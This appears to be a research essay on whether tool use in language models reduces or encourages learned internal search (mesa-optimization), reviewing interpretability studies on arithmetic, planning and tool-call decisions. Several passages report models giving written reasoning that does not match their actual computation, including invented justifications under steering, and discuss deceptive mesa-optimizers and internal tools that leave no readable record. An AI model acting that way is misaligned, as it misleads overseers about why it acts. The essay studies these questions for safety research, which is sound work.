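Besides diversity, the paper's other reason to expect search is that training favors compact solutions, which search can provide. Compression helps most when tasks differ in detail but share a general structure, as chess positions do. A classifier trained on random noise has no structure to exploit, so compression is unlikely to help it.

A network's limited size strengthens this preference, because training has to get as much performance as it can out of the available space. A tool such as a calculator could relieve some of that pressure, because the network would not need to store arithmetic procedures in its weights. That would leave more room for heuristics and less need to replace them with a compact search algorithm. But training might instead use the space for a better search algorithm.

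*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* doubts that compression matters much. The shortest program for a task is often a search, but only if running time is ignored. A neural network has a fixed number of operations and a fixed amount of memory for each output, and any that it uses for search are unavailable for running a better policy. According to the post, gradient descent does not favour short programs nearly enough to make up for this. The post makes an exception for domains such as randomized mazes, which have too few regularities for heuristics to exploit.

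In the toy model, this objection amounts to a lower *k* before any tool is present. If each bit of search displaces heuristics worth 0.4 bits, *k* is 0.6 and the best *x* is 30. A calculator could then have the unwelcome side effect of raising *k* again, because taking arithmetic out of the network frees some of the operations that arithmetic used, so search displaces fewer heuristics.

### Memory and time limits

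Hubinger and colleagues also expect mesa-optimization to be easier in a system that can save information and recall it later, a property they call statefulness. Search often produces intermediate results, such as the value of a partial plan, and a system that can store them has more time to finish the search. Without storage, it must complete the whole search before it produces its output, which implicitly penalizes slow algorithms.

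Tool results can serve as this kind of memory, because they stay in the model's input. The paper notes that limited computing power puts a maximum on *x* in the toy model. If a network could manage only 40 bits of search in each instance, it would stop there, even if 50 would be better. Stored results that raised the limit would let it reach 50. A language model can already write notes in its chain of thought, but tools add intermediate results that are more likely to be correct. If a search depends on stored results, developers can at least read part of it.

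Penalties on computing time, by contrast, discourage search at run time, which according to the paper makes it better for training to work out good heuristics in advance. A developer could combine a time penalty with tools. Penalising only the network's computation would encourage the network to write a program that searches, while penalising the tool's computation as well would favour heuristics in both the network and the programs it writes.

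Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, later gave a reason why time penalties might fail. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* considers tasks such as classifying an image using a given set of training examples. For a handful of these tasks, a table of stored answers would be fast. As the number of tasks grows, looking up answers takes longer, while a learning algorithm takes the same time per task. At some point, the fastest solution is to search for a good model each time. A reader objected that a fast program could identify the task and run a stored policy for it, and expected good heuristics to be faster than learning even with unlimited inputs.

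*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* is more optimistic about speed, arguing that a preference for fast programs generally works against deceptive mesa-optimizers, which behave well in training so that training will select them. It also points out that neural network training has a built-in preference for simplicity, so a preference for speed never acts alone. If Hubinger's argument is correct, tools that greatly extend what a model can work on could be risky, because a penalty that prevents search over a narrow range of tasks might not prevent it over a much wider one.

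### Does learning to search cost the same everywhere?

The model assumes that *f*(*x*) does not depend on *N*. According to the paper, optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in every environment, so learning it should be about as hard however many environments there are. One reader of the forum post called this "blatantly false" for any optimizer less general than AIXI, an idealized agent, including humans. Efficient search relies on knowledge of the domain, and training has to build that knowledge in. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way connections is easy if the network has no loops, but hard in general. A search method that relies on the absence of loops won't carry over to networks that have them.

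According to the reply in the discussion, environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need, and less in how hard it is to learn to optimize. The paper now says only that this difficulty should be "relatively independent" of the environment. The reader had the opposite intuition, and neither side offered data.

When the number of instances *N* doubles from 100 to 200, the effect on the best *x* depends on how the cost of learning to search, *x*² at *N* = 100, changes. If the cost stays the same, the best *x* doubles from 50 to 100. If it grows with the square root of *N*, the best *x* rises only to about 71. If it doubles along with *N*, the best *x* remains 50, and if it grows faster than *N*, the best *x* falls. More diverse environments therefore favour search only where the cost of learning to search grows more slowly than the number of instances. That is plausible for a family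 of mazes, which one path-finding method can solve, and less so for a mixture of chess, tax advice and protein design.

The results about tools hold up better. Even if the cost grows in proportion to *N*, a tool that adds a fixed 30 bits leaves *x* at 50, one that multiplies the value of search by 0.6 lowers *x* to 30, and one that multiplies that value by 1.2 raises *x* to 60. But tools would no longer encourage search by widening the range of tasks, because the best *x* would no longer rise with *N*.

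## Whether arithmetic and code execution are search

Premise 3 is that the computation a tool takes over either is search or makes a search unnecessary. A search has candidates, an objective and selection by score. Tools differ in how many of these parts they contain, as a simple number puzzle can show.

### One puzzle and four kinds of tool

The puzzle is to make 72 from 3, 5, 8 and 25, using each number once and any of the four basic operations. One answer is 25 × 3 − 8 + 5, and another is (8 − 5) × 25 − 3. There are 4! = 24 orders for the numbers, 4³ = 64 ways to choose the three operations between them, and 5 ways to place the brackets. That makes 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions, many of them duplicates, because 25 × 3 and 3 × 25 are counted separately.

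A model with a calculator might first send it (25 + 5) × 3 − 8, which gives 82, and then (25 − 5) × 3 + 8, which gives 68. The calculator evaluates one expression at a time and never receives the target, 72, so it cannot identify 68 as the closer attempt. It would return the same two numbers if the target were 82, even though the first attempt would then be correct. The model proposes the expressions, compares the results with the target and either stops or tries another.

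A code interpreter that runs a fixed procedure does not search, however long the program is. Suppose a user asks for a way to combine four numbers to make 72, and the model writes a Python program that multiplies the largest by the smallest, subtracts the second largest and adds the remaining number. The program returns 72, but it would also return 72 if the user had asked for 73, because it only applies a fixed heuristic. Any comparison of different ways to combine the numbers happened before the program ran.

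The model could instead write a loop that evaluates the 7,680 expressions one by one and stops at the first that equals 72. This program fully meets the definition of an optimizer, and it compares the candidates outside the network. The model still supplies the objective, because it has to turn the user's request into code, and it may do this incorrectly. If the code omits the rule that each number may appear only once, the program could return 8 × 3 × 3. The code also has to handle expressions such as 25 ÷ (8 − 5 − 3), which would otherwise stop the program with a division by zero.

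A dedicated solver for such puzzles takes the four numbers and the target from the model and returns an expression. Programmers wrote both the search procedure and the rule that the result must equal the target, so this is hard-coded optimization in the strict sense. With a general constraint solver, the model has to state the rules of the puzzle as well as the target of 72.

| Tool | Candidates | Objective | Selection | Who supplies the objective |
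|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | None | None | None | Nobody; the target stays with the model |
| Interpreter, fixed procedure | None | None | None | Nobody; the target stays with the model |
| Interpreter, search program | 7,680 expressions | "Equals 72" | The first expression that passes | The model, in code |
| Dedicated solver | Expressions the solver generates | "Equals the target" | The solver's own procedure | Programmers write the rule; the model enters 72 |

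Only the search program and the solver perform search. A calculator can still make a search unnecessary if a formula gives the best option directly. Suppose a farmer wants to enclose the largest possible rectangle with 1,738 metres of fence. A network could compare several shapes, or it could use the rule that a square is best and divide 1,738 by 4 to get sides of 434.5 metres. If unreliable division was all that kept the network from using the rule, a calculator removes the need to compare shapes. In such cases, premise 3 holds even for a calculator. A calculator doesn't remove the need for search in the puzzle, because no simple formula leads from four numbers and a target to the right expression.

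### How language models do arithmetic without a tool

Premise 3 would also hold for calculators if networks did their own arithmetic by search, but interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside networks, have found networks using other methods. In a search, a network could conceivably divide 95 by 5 by representing several possible answers, multiplying each by 5 and keeping the one that gives 95.

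In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems. They patched activations from one problem into another to find the neurons that mattered. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for arithmetic in the middle and later layers. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the problem. For example, one neuron relevant to 226 − 68 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the model answers 158 because many neurons raise that answer's score.

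The researchers could match 91 percent of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 percent. The model could still answer many of these problems because other patterns supported the same answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They also studied copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training. The mechanism was already the main source of correct answers at the earliest stage at which the model did arithmetic well, and they found no sign that it had replaced an earlier method.

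In the mechanism that the researchers describe, the last step scores every possible answer directly from patterns in the question, and the network usually outputs the highest-scoring one. No step takes 158 as a proposal, adds 68 and checks whether the sum is 226. Picking the highest score might look like a selection among candidates, but a language model produces every word this way, and image classifiers, which Hubinger and colleagues do not generally count as optimizers, also score all their possible labels.

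Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method. They studied three models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B from the earlier work, on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The networks represent a number *a* by its size and by its position on several circles, given by

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

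Each circle works like a clock face. On the circle with *T* = 10, the number 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9. Moving 9 places on from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of the sum, 95. On the circle with *T* = 100, the same operation leads to 95 itself. The position of the sum follows from the positions of the two numbers by trigonometry, so the network doesn't have to try out possible sums.

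To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, the researchers replaced the activations for one of the numbers with values from their formula. For addition, this raised the score of the correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations. For multiplication by 1.5, the figures were 5.16 and 7.86, so the circles explain multiplication less well than addition.

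*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorized table of one-digit sums to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. The model uses the same table in tasks that don't look like arithmetic, such as predicting the year in a journal citation from the volume number. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

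The model can also use one result to compute another. For (4 + 5) × 3, it first represents 9 and then reaches 27. This calculation takes several steps, but the model doesn't compare alternatives. By contrast, when the same model writes a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues often find several possible rhyme words in its activations before it begins the second line, which is closer to search.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match the computation they had found. A model's explanation of how it solved the 72 puzzle would therefore be weak evidence of whether it had searched internally.

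These studies disagree about how systematic internal arithmetic is. Nikankin and colleagues regard features like the circles as part of a larger collection of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a definite algorithm for addition. On either account, the network computes the answer from the numbers without proposing and comparing candidates, so neither mechanism meets the definition of search.

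Search also did not appear in a model trained on a written procedure. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on arithmetic problems worked out step by step in Indonesian. The model first learned to follow the steps, and later in training it also learned to retrieve intermediate results without working them out.

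The evidence is strongest for short problems. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers small enough for the model to write the answer as a single token. The models in all these studies are small or old by current standards. Lindsey et al. say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. None of the studies was designed to look for search, and none included a puzzle like making 72, where search would be more useful to a network.

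The difficulty with premise 2 also applies to long calculations, where a calculator may add an ability without replacing one. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey, lists adding large integers among the tasks that models still get wrong. One reason is that the procedures they learn often fail on numbers longer than those in training.

### A calculator inside the network

In *IGC*, Dietz and Klakow (2025) built a calculator into a language model, which provides a useful test of whether a tool has to be outside the network to take search out of it. Their Integrated Gated Calculator sits after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B and has three parts. The first reads the two numbers and the operation from the network's activations, the second computes the result with fixed arithmetic code, and the third writes the result back into the activations that produce the answer. Training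 adjusts the first and third parts, which have 17 million parameters, and leaves the arithmetic and the rest of the network unchanged.

The modified model answered 98 to 99 percent of the problems correctly on a standard test of the four operations with numbers of up to five digits, without writing a tool call or intermediate steps. The calculator runs between one layer and the next, so it is internal for the purposes of a probe or an activation intervention. But like the external calculator, it does not search, because it receives one operation and two numbers and returns one result.

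If an engineer replaced the arithmetic code with the loop over 7,680 expressions, the network would contain a real search, much like the tree search that TreeQN's designers built in. That alone would not make the network a mesa-optimizer, just as a hard-coded route planner does not make the maze agent one. The argument depends on whether a computation compares candidates and whether training created it, and neither can be determined from where the computation is located.

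A tool's location affects what developers can see and what else the network can do with it. An external call leaves a record in the transcript. Dietz and Klakow propose including their internal calculator from the start of training, so that the network can learn to use arithmetic as a step in harder problems. The current version runs only once per problem, after the user's message, so it could not score a series of expressions. A version that ran many times before the model wrote its answer could give an internal search fast, accurate results without leaving tool calls for developers to read.

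The experiment also bears on whether a network will leave a computation to an available tool. Dietz and Klakow tested a version with an additional trainable path around the calculator. Its accuracy varied more during training and ended up lower than without the path. They suspect that the path learned its own approximate method before the network had learned to use the calculator. If so, training can favour a worse internal method over an exact tool because the internal method is quicker to learn.

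### Arithmetic as a part of search

One objection is that this separates calculators too sharply from search, since searching includes evaluating candidates. Demski's forum post *Selection vs Control* describes a typical selection process as constructing an option, getting feedback on its quality and trying again. In the puzzle, that feedback depends on arithmetic, so a model that sends expressions to a calculator until one equals 72 is searching with the calculator's help.

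The objection is correct, but it doesn't support premise 3. The model still has to do the rest of the search, as it does with the tool that only computes SHA-256.

How much work remains for the model depends partly on the resources each evaluation takes. Demski points out that a process can rely on brute force when evaluation takes few resources, and in the extreme case check every option, but has to choose carefully what to check when evaluation takes many. A Python loop can evaluate all 7,680 expressions in a fraction of a second. With a calculator, the model has to write a new call for each expression, so it needs a good way to choose the next one. It might notice that 25 × 3 is 75, only 3 too many, and that adding 5 − 8 removes the difference. The network could do this with a heuristic or by comparing several approaches in its activations, and a reader could not tell which from a log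 with the single call 25 × 3 − 8 + 5.

### Redescribing arithmetic as optimization

A second objection is that the line between arithmetic and optimization is arbitrary, because one can describe almost any computation as optimization. For example, one could say that a calculator given 25 × 3 returns the number closest to the true product. All numbers are then candidates, the distance from the true product is the objective to minimize, and 75 is the best choice.

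Square roots make the objection more plausible. Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* describes Python's calculation of √2 as an optimization problem. A program starts with an estimate *x* and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* is the square root of 2. In practice, Python uses a standard square-root routine, which need not work this way. But a programmer could write a calculator's square-root key this way, and it would then run a small hard-coded optimizer.

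The 2019 definition avoids the general problem by requiring the system itself to represent an objective and search through candidates. A program for long multiplication stores digits and partial results, but it has no set of possible products and no score for comparing them. Those exist only in a description of the program as search. The gradient-descent program for √2 does calculate a score and use it to improve its estimate.

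Flint instead defines an optimizing system as one that tends to reach a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. A program that approximates √2 by repeatedly improving an estimate fits this definition, because if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running, later steps will correct the change. Long multiplication doesn't correct such changes. To multiply 25 by 3, a program might add 60 and 15, and if someone changes the 60 to 50, the result is 65. Flint also says that a network that identifies faces in a single pass is not an optimizing system, which suggests that a network that adds two numbers in one pass is not one either.

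The two tests can give different results. The loop over 7,680 expressions is clearly an optimizer under the 2019 definition, but it is only partly robust under Flint's test. If someone moves the loop back to an earlier expression, it repeats some work and still finds a solution, but if someone moves it past the last solution, it finds nothing.

Flint would also object to asking which part of a system is the optimizer, and compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. A model and a calculator that reach 72 together could count as one optimizing system, with no fact about which of them does the optimizing. That may describe the system's behaviour well, but the argument about tools is about what training builds into the network, so it needs a definition that distinguishes the network from the calculator.

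Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, gives a reason not to judge a part by its contribution to the whole. A person could not earn money without a liver, but the liver is not optimizing the person's bank balance. Similarly, a model may need a calculator to solve the puzzle, but that does not mean the calculator has the objective of making 72. Filan wants a definition of an optimizer that people could apply by examining an algorithm without running it, but wrote in a later review that he knew of none.

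Without such a definition, some cases remain unclear. Even the fixed recipe for the puzzle has to find the largest of four numbers by comparing them and selecting one. This does not seem to make the recipe a search, because the numbers are inputs to a step, not alternative answers to the puzzle. But that judgement depends on the level at which one describes the program, much as the number of instances in the toy model depended on how one divided the environment.

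Demski suggests that some disagreements of this kind may come more from how people analyse a system than from what kind of system it is. He also questions whether safety researchers should look only at selection. A guided missile might track its target and calculate a course from a formula, without comparing possible courses. It would not be an optimizer under the 2019 definition, though it steers toward a goal. If a broader definition included such systems, a calculator could make a network a better optimizer by making its formulas more accurate. Under that definition, the calculator in the fence example would have removed a search without removing an optimizer.

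An even broader definition that counts multiplication itself as optimization would make premise 3 true for every calculator. But it would add little support to the safety argument, because the calculator would take over a procedure whose only objective is to find the correct product. The network could still use whatever method it had for comparing plans.

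## Whether choosing and combining tools is internal planning

Premise 4 is that the network can choose and combine tools without internal search. If the premise is false, a network could use tools for all its arithmetic and still benefit from learning to compare plans internally.

### Three decisions and three explanations

Suppose a user asks what seven return train tickets from Paris to Milan will cost in dollars, and the model has a fare lookup, a currency converter and a calculator. The model has to decide whether to call a tool, since it could instead guess from fares in its training data. If it calls one, it has to choose which. It also has to combine several calls in the right order, because it can't convert or multiply a fare until the lookup returns one.

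A network could make each of these decisions in three ways.

| Decision | Learned habit | Written plan | Search in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | A question about current prices triggers a call | The model writes that the fares it remembers may be out of date | The network estimates how well it would do with and without a tool, and takes the better option |
| Which tool to call | "Tickets" and two city names trigger the fare lookup | The model goes through the tools in writing and says which one fits | The network represents what each tool would contribute and picks the most useful |
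| How to combine calls | A fare in euros triggers the converter, and a price for one person triggers a multiplication | The model writes "look up, convert, multiply" and follows its list | The network represents several sequences of calls and picks the one most likely to give the answer |

Premise 4 is false only if the last column describes what happens, because comparing options in a written plan is not internal search. The middle column can explain the choice of calls only if the written plan guides them. If the network has already selected a call before the text is written, and the text only justifies it, something else must explain the choice.

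A model can make a long, competent sequence of tool calls out of habit. In the ticket example, each result makes the next step obvious, so a network that only reacted to the latest result could make all three calls correctly.

### Four marks of internal search

Under the definition of internal search used here, researchers would have to find four things in the activations:

1. **Alternatives represented.** The network represents at least two candidate actions, plans or outputs before it commits to one.
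2. **Alternatives compared.** Each candidate has something that works as a score, and the scores determine which candidate wins.
3. **An objective that does the comparing.** The scores reflect how well each candidate serves a goal that the network represents, such as finding the correct price, and not just how strongly the prompt suggests it.
4. **A causal effect on the output.** Changing a candidate or its score changes what the network does, in the expected direction.

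Probes can provide evidence for the first mark, but testing the fourth requires intervening on activations. The second and third are harder to establish because researchers have to find the scores and work out what they measure.

Image classifiers lack the third mark because their scores measure how closely a picture resembles each category, not how well a label would serve a goal.

### An agent that learned to plan

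The best positive evidence comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so looking ahead helps a great deal. The agent's designers gave it no simulator of the game and no planning procedure, but its recurrent network ran three rounds of computation before each move and carried its activations forward from one round to the next.

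The researchers guessed that a planning agent would track two facts about each square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They trained simple probes to decode these facts from its activations. The smallest probes had 160 parameters and used only the activations for a single square, yet they did far better than probes given the board itself. Across the board, the decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

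As the agent computed, these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several parts growing at once. In one level, the agent first formed an obvious route that turned out to be impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which box it would push to which target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

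Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for one box. Normally, the agent took the short route. The researchers altered the activations so that they represented squares on the short route as "never used" and the start of the long route as part of the plan. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts in the agent-route levels and 56 to 81 percent in the box-route levels, depending on the layer altered. With vectors from untrained probes, the averages were 28 to 34 percent and 4 to 32 percent.

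This is strong evidence for the fourth mark, and the abandoned routes are good evidence for the first. The evidence for comparison is weaker because it consists of examples in which the network replaces a poor route with a better one. Bush and colleagues did not isolate a score for each route or a representation of the goal that produces such scores, so we infer the network's objective from how its plans improve.

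The experiment still shows that training can produce internal planning without a built-in planner, which the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers had only suggested. The researchers found similar evidence in a second type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. A comparable finding for tools would show a language model forming, revising and acting on alternative sequences of tool calls.

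### Deciding whether to call a tool

Researchers have focused more on how models decide whether to call a tool than on how they choose among tools or combine calls. The decision to call a tool has only two outcomes, and in many models the first token of the answer shows which one the model chose.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether models that reason in text before acting have already decided whether to call a tool when the reasoning begins, or decide during it. They tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks in which only some requests need a tool. They recorded activations just before the first word of reasoning and trained probes to predict from them whether the model would eventually call a tool.

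The probes had an AUROC above 90 percent in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 95 percent in three. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a tool call than to one without, so guessing would give 50 percent. The probes did worse early in the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 100 percent by the end. The early and final readings agreed in more than 80 percent of cases, so the reasoning could still change the outcome in some cases.

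To test for a causal effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a vector by subtracting the average activations before "no call" decisions from the average before "call" decisions. Adding this vector pushed a model toward calling a tool, and subtracting it pushed the model away. They report that this changed decisions in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest settings, with written reasoning switched on, the rates ranged from 11 to 79 percent. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

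The written reasoning often justified the altered decision. In one example, a user asked a model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it could not play music. With the steering vector, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models judged cases from one benchmark in which steering had caused Qwen3-4B to call a tool. They agreed on the classification of 58 cases, including 53 in which the reasoning supported the call with invented facts, default values or user intentions.

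This is a problem for the idea that written plans explain tool choice, since a model can write a plausible reason for a call that has another cause. But the researchers applied the vector both before and throughout the reasoning, so the experiment does not show that the initial state alone determined the outcome. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned in text. On the same benchmark, the strongest steering toward a call changed 62 percent of decisions with written reasoning and 29 percent without it. The text may therefore have helped the altered preference affect the final action.

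Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict whether it needs a tool. They built tasks that range from easy to practically impossible without one. An easy arithmetic task is 235 × 48, and a hard one is multiplying numbers in the trillions. They had each model answer without tools, recorded whether it failed, and used a probe to predict failure from the activations at the end of the prompt. Across six models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. Within a single difficulty level it was still between 0.83 and 0.96, so the probe was not just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

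The models made poor use of this information. With an ordinary prompt, the smallest model made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. Sun and colleagues used their probe to choose an opening sentence for each answer, which said either that the model could solve the problem directly or that it needed a tool. This reduced calls by 38 percent and accuracy by only 1.7 percent.

*Therefore I am. I Think* concerns what the model will do, whereas Sun and colleagues' probe predicts whether the model would fail without help. Tatsat and Shater (2026) used a third kind of label in *Beyond the Black Box*, where they trained probes to predict whether the correct next step in a multi-step task was a tool call. They first broke the activations of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B into sparse features, patterns that are mostly inactive and that each tend to respond to one concept. Removing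 the most informative features changed the probes' predictions. Tatsat and Shater point out that this explains the probes but does not show that the features control the model's own tool calls.

### A default and a set of brakes

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a model decides whether to call a tool. The researchers found that changing one verb in a coding request could reverse the decision. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They collected 500 such pairs of prompts, using 300 to find the mechanism behind the decision and 200 to test it.

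Patching the activations at one layer from a "write" prompt into the matching "discuss" prompt produced a call in every test case. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt to get a tool-call vector. Adding this vector caused calls and subtracting it prevented them, including for web searches, database queries and emails, once the researchers had adjusted its strength. In the middle of long customer-service tasks with 16 to 43 tools, subtracting it prevented 36.7 percent of the calls the model would have made, and adding it caused a call in 70.0 percent of turns that would otherwise have been text.

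Gong and colleagues then traced how this state arises. The instructions that show the model how to format a tool call create a strong tendency to make one. With the full instructions, the probability of a call in response to a neutral coding request was about 0.85. Verbs such as "discuss" activate features that suppress this tendency, lowering the probability to about 0.004. When the researchers switched off the five strongest suppressing features, the model called a tool on 25.5 percent of the "discuss" prompts. Suppression also had the larger effect in the six other models they tested.

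A default that certain words can override is close to a textbook heuristic, and the network can follow it without predicting the result of a call. The evidence is limited because the researchers traced the mechanism on coding prompts they had selected for showing a clear reversal, and Qwen3-8B answered them without written reasoning. They also say the work does not resolve in detail how the model turns a request into the tool-call state. On harder requests, a more deliberate process could feed into the same vector.

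### Why an early decision is not a search

A model may settle on a tool call before it writes any reasoning either because it deliberated internally or because the decision involved no deliberation. A simple spam filter, for example, adds up fixed weights for the words in a message and determines whether to block it before anyone reads it. A probe could predict the result from the running total, and an intervention on the total could reverse it, even though the filter never compares the consequences of blocking the message with those of letting it through.

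The experiments on call decisions provide good evidence of a causal effect but little evidence of the other three marks. Each steering vector defines a line between "call" and "no call". A network could arrive at a position on that line by comparing the two options or by responding directly to cues in the request. Intervening on the position cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it acts after any comparison has finished.

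Evidence of search would include separate estimates of the model's performance with and without a tool, both of which affected its choice. Sun and colleagues may have found part of this, since their probe decodes something like the chance of failure without a tool. But the models' many unnecessary calls suggest that they do not weigh this estimate against the downside of a call. Training may have put little pressure on them to do so, because a reward that depends only on the final answer does not penalize extra calls, and a habit of calling tools whenever they are available can score very well. A model penalized for each call might learn a different mechanism.

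Hidden decision-making is a safety problem whether or not it involves search. If developers rely on a model's written reasoning to learn why it sent an email, an unstated heuristic could mislead them as easily as a hidden plan. Premise 4 is narrower, and the evidence on this first decision is mostly consistent with it.

### Choosing which tool to call

With many tools, the network has more than two options, so comparing them is more useful. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged a model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool to get one vector per tool. They could predict which tool a new request needed by finding the nearest vector, and steer the model from one tool to another by adding the difference between the two tools' vectors.

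In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering produced the intended call for 56 to 78 percent of the pairs of tools from a list of 15. Without steering, the models named the intended tool in at most 1 percent of cases. Steering at the last layer could work simply by making the tool's name more likely. But in the middle layers of the three models that the researchers examined closely, steering worked better than a vector that only raised the name's score, so some of the choice takes place before the network prepares its output.

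These results could suggest that the models compare alternatives. Requests about equally close to two tool vectors were more likely to lead to a wrong call, and this closeness predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from one tool's vector toward another's, the call changed abruptly at a single point, as it would if the model chose the tool with the higher score. But the researchers calculated the distances themselves, and the models may not use them.

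Even if it does, the scores may only measure how well a request matches a tool's topic. A separate program that saw only the user's request could identify the right tool about as well as the model's activations could. Steering also failed for tools with nearly the same meaning, and never switched a model between sending an email and sending a message. With a list of real programming interfaces, it usually moved the model to the right subject area, but to the right interface only about a third of the time. A classifier can match a request to the nearest category without predicting what each tool would return.

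The arguments that models wrote after a switch also suggest that they had not planned the whole call. In one case, the researchers steered a model from a translation tool to a calculator, and it wrote "translate('hello', 'fr')" as the expression to evaluate. In other cases, the model adapted its arguments to the new tool, but it made similar changes when the researchers only supplied the new tool's name and let it continue. The model may therefore choose a name first and work out the rest of the call afterwards.

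### Planning a few words ahead

Combining tool calls requires a network to account for text it has not yet written. Researchers have studied this ability in ordinary text as latent planning, in which a network represents a future output in its activations and that representation shapes the text leading up to it. Latent planning is broader than internal search, because a network can prepare for a single goal without considering others.

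Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a representation of a future word as a latent plan only if it causes the model to produce both that word and a suitable lead-up to it. They argue that being able to read a future word from the activations is not enough. A probe could predict many future outputs of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the program does no planning.

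One test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to take account of the word that comes after the article. Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. The larger models had active features for words such as "accountant" before they wrote the article. Turning these features off made "an" less likely where it was correct, and strengthening them corrected many errors.

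This meets the fourth mark but gives no sign of the second or third. The network represents "accountant" because the sentence describes one, and the article follows from that representation. This account includes no step in which the network compares "accountant" with "bookkeeper".

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it normally ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". The model had represented two alternatives, and suppressing one changed the whole line. The experiment does not show why the model normally chose "rabbit". The model might have compared how good a line each word would make, or "rabbit" might simply have had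 a stronger association with the carrot in the first line.

Gemma-2-2B handles the same task differently. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave it the "grab it" line, and it replied with a line ending in "habit". They tested whether any feature pointed to a future word, and whether suppressing that feature changed both the future word and the words leading up to it. No feature passed both tests. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write the word, so the researchers conclude that the model improvised the rhyme.

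The same small model did plan in some programming tasks, which are more relevant to tool use because a call to a code interpreter is itself a program. One task was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. The model's correct program sorted the digits, and a feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote the first line of code. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model started a different program that failed the tests. They found planning in some tasks and improvisation in others, and sometimes both in the same program.

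How far ahead models plan seems to depend on their size and type. Hanna and Ameisen found that their larger Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom used it to shape the rest of the line. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared models of up to 70 billion parameters from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, in up to 63 percent of attempts. The others kept relying on the last word of the first line and made almost no use of the information at the line break.

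Some of the disagreement may come from methods, since these researchers tested different features, positions and kinds of intervention. But Ma and Rui used the same procedure on every model and still found a difference, so at least part of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. The open models in these studies are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so their failure to plan a rhyme is weak evidence about those systems, particularly as Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models.

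### How many alternatives a model keeps

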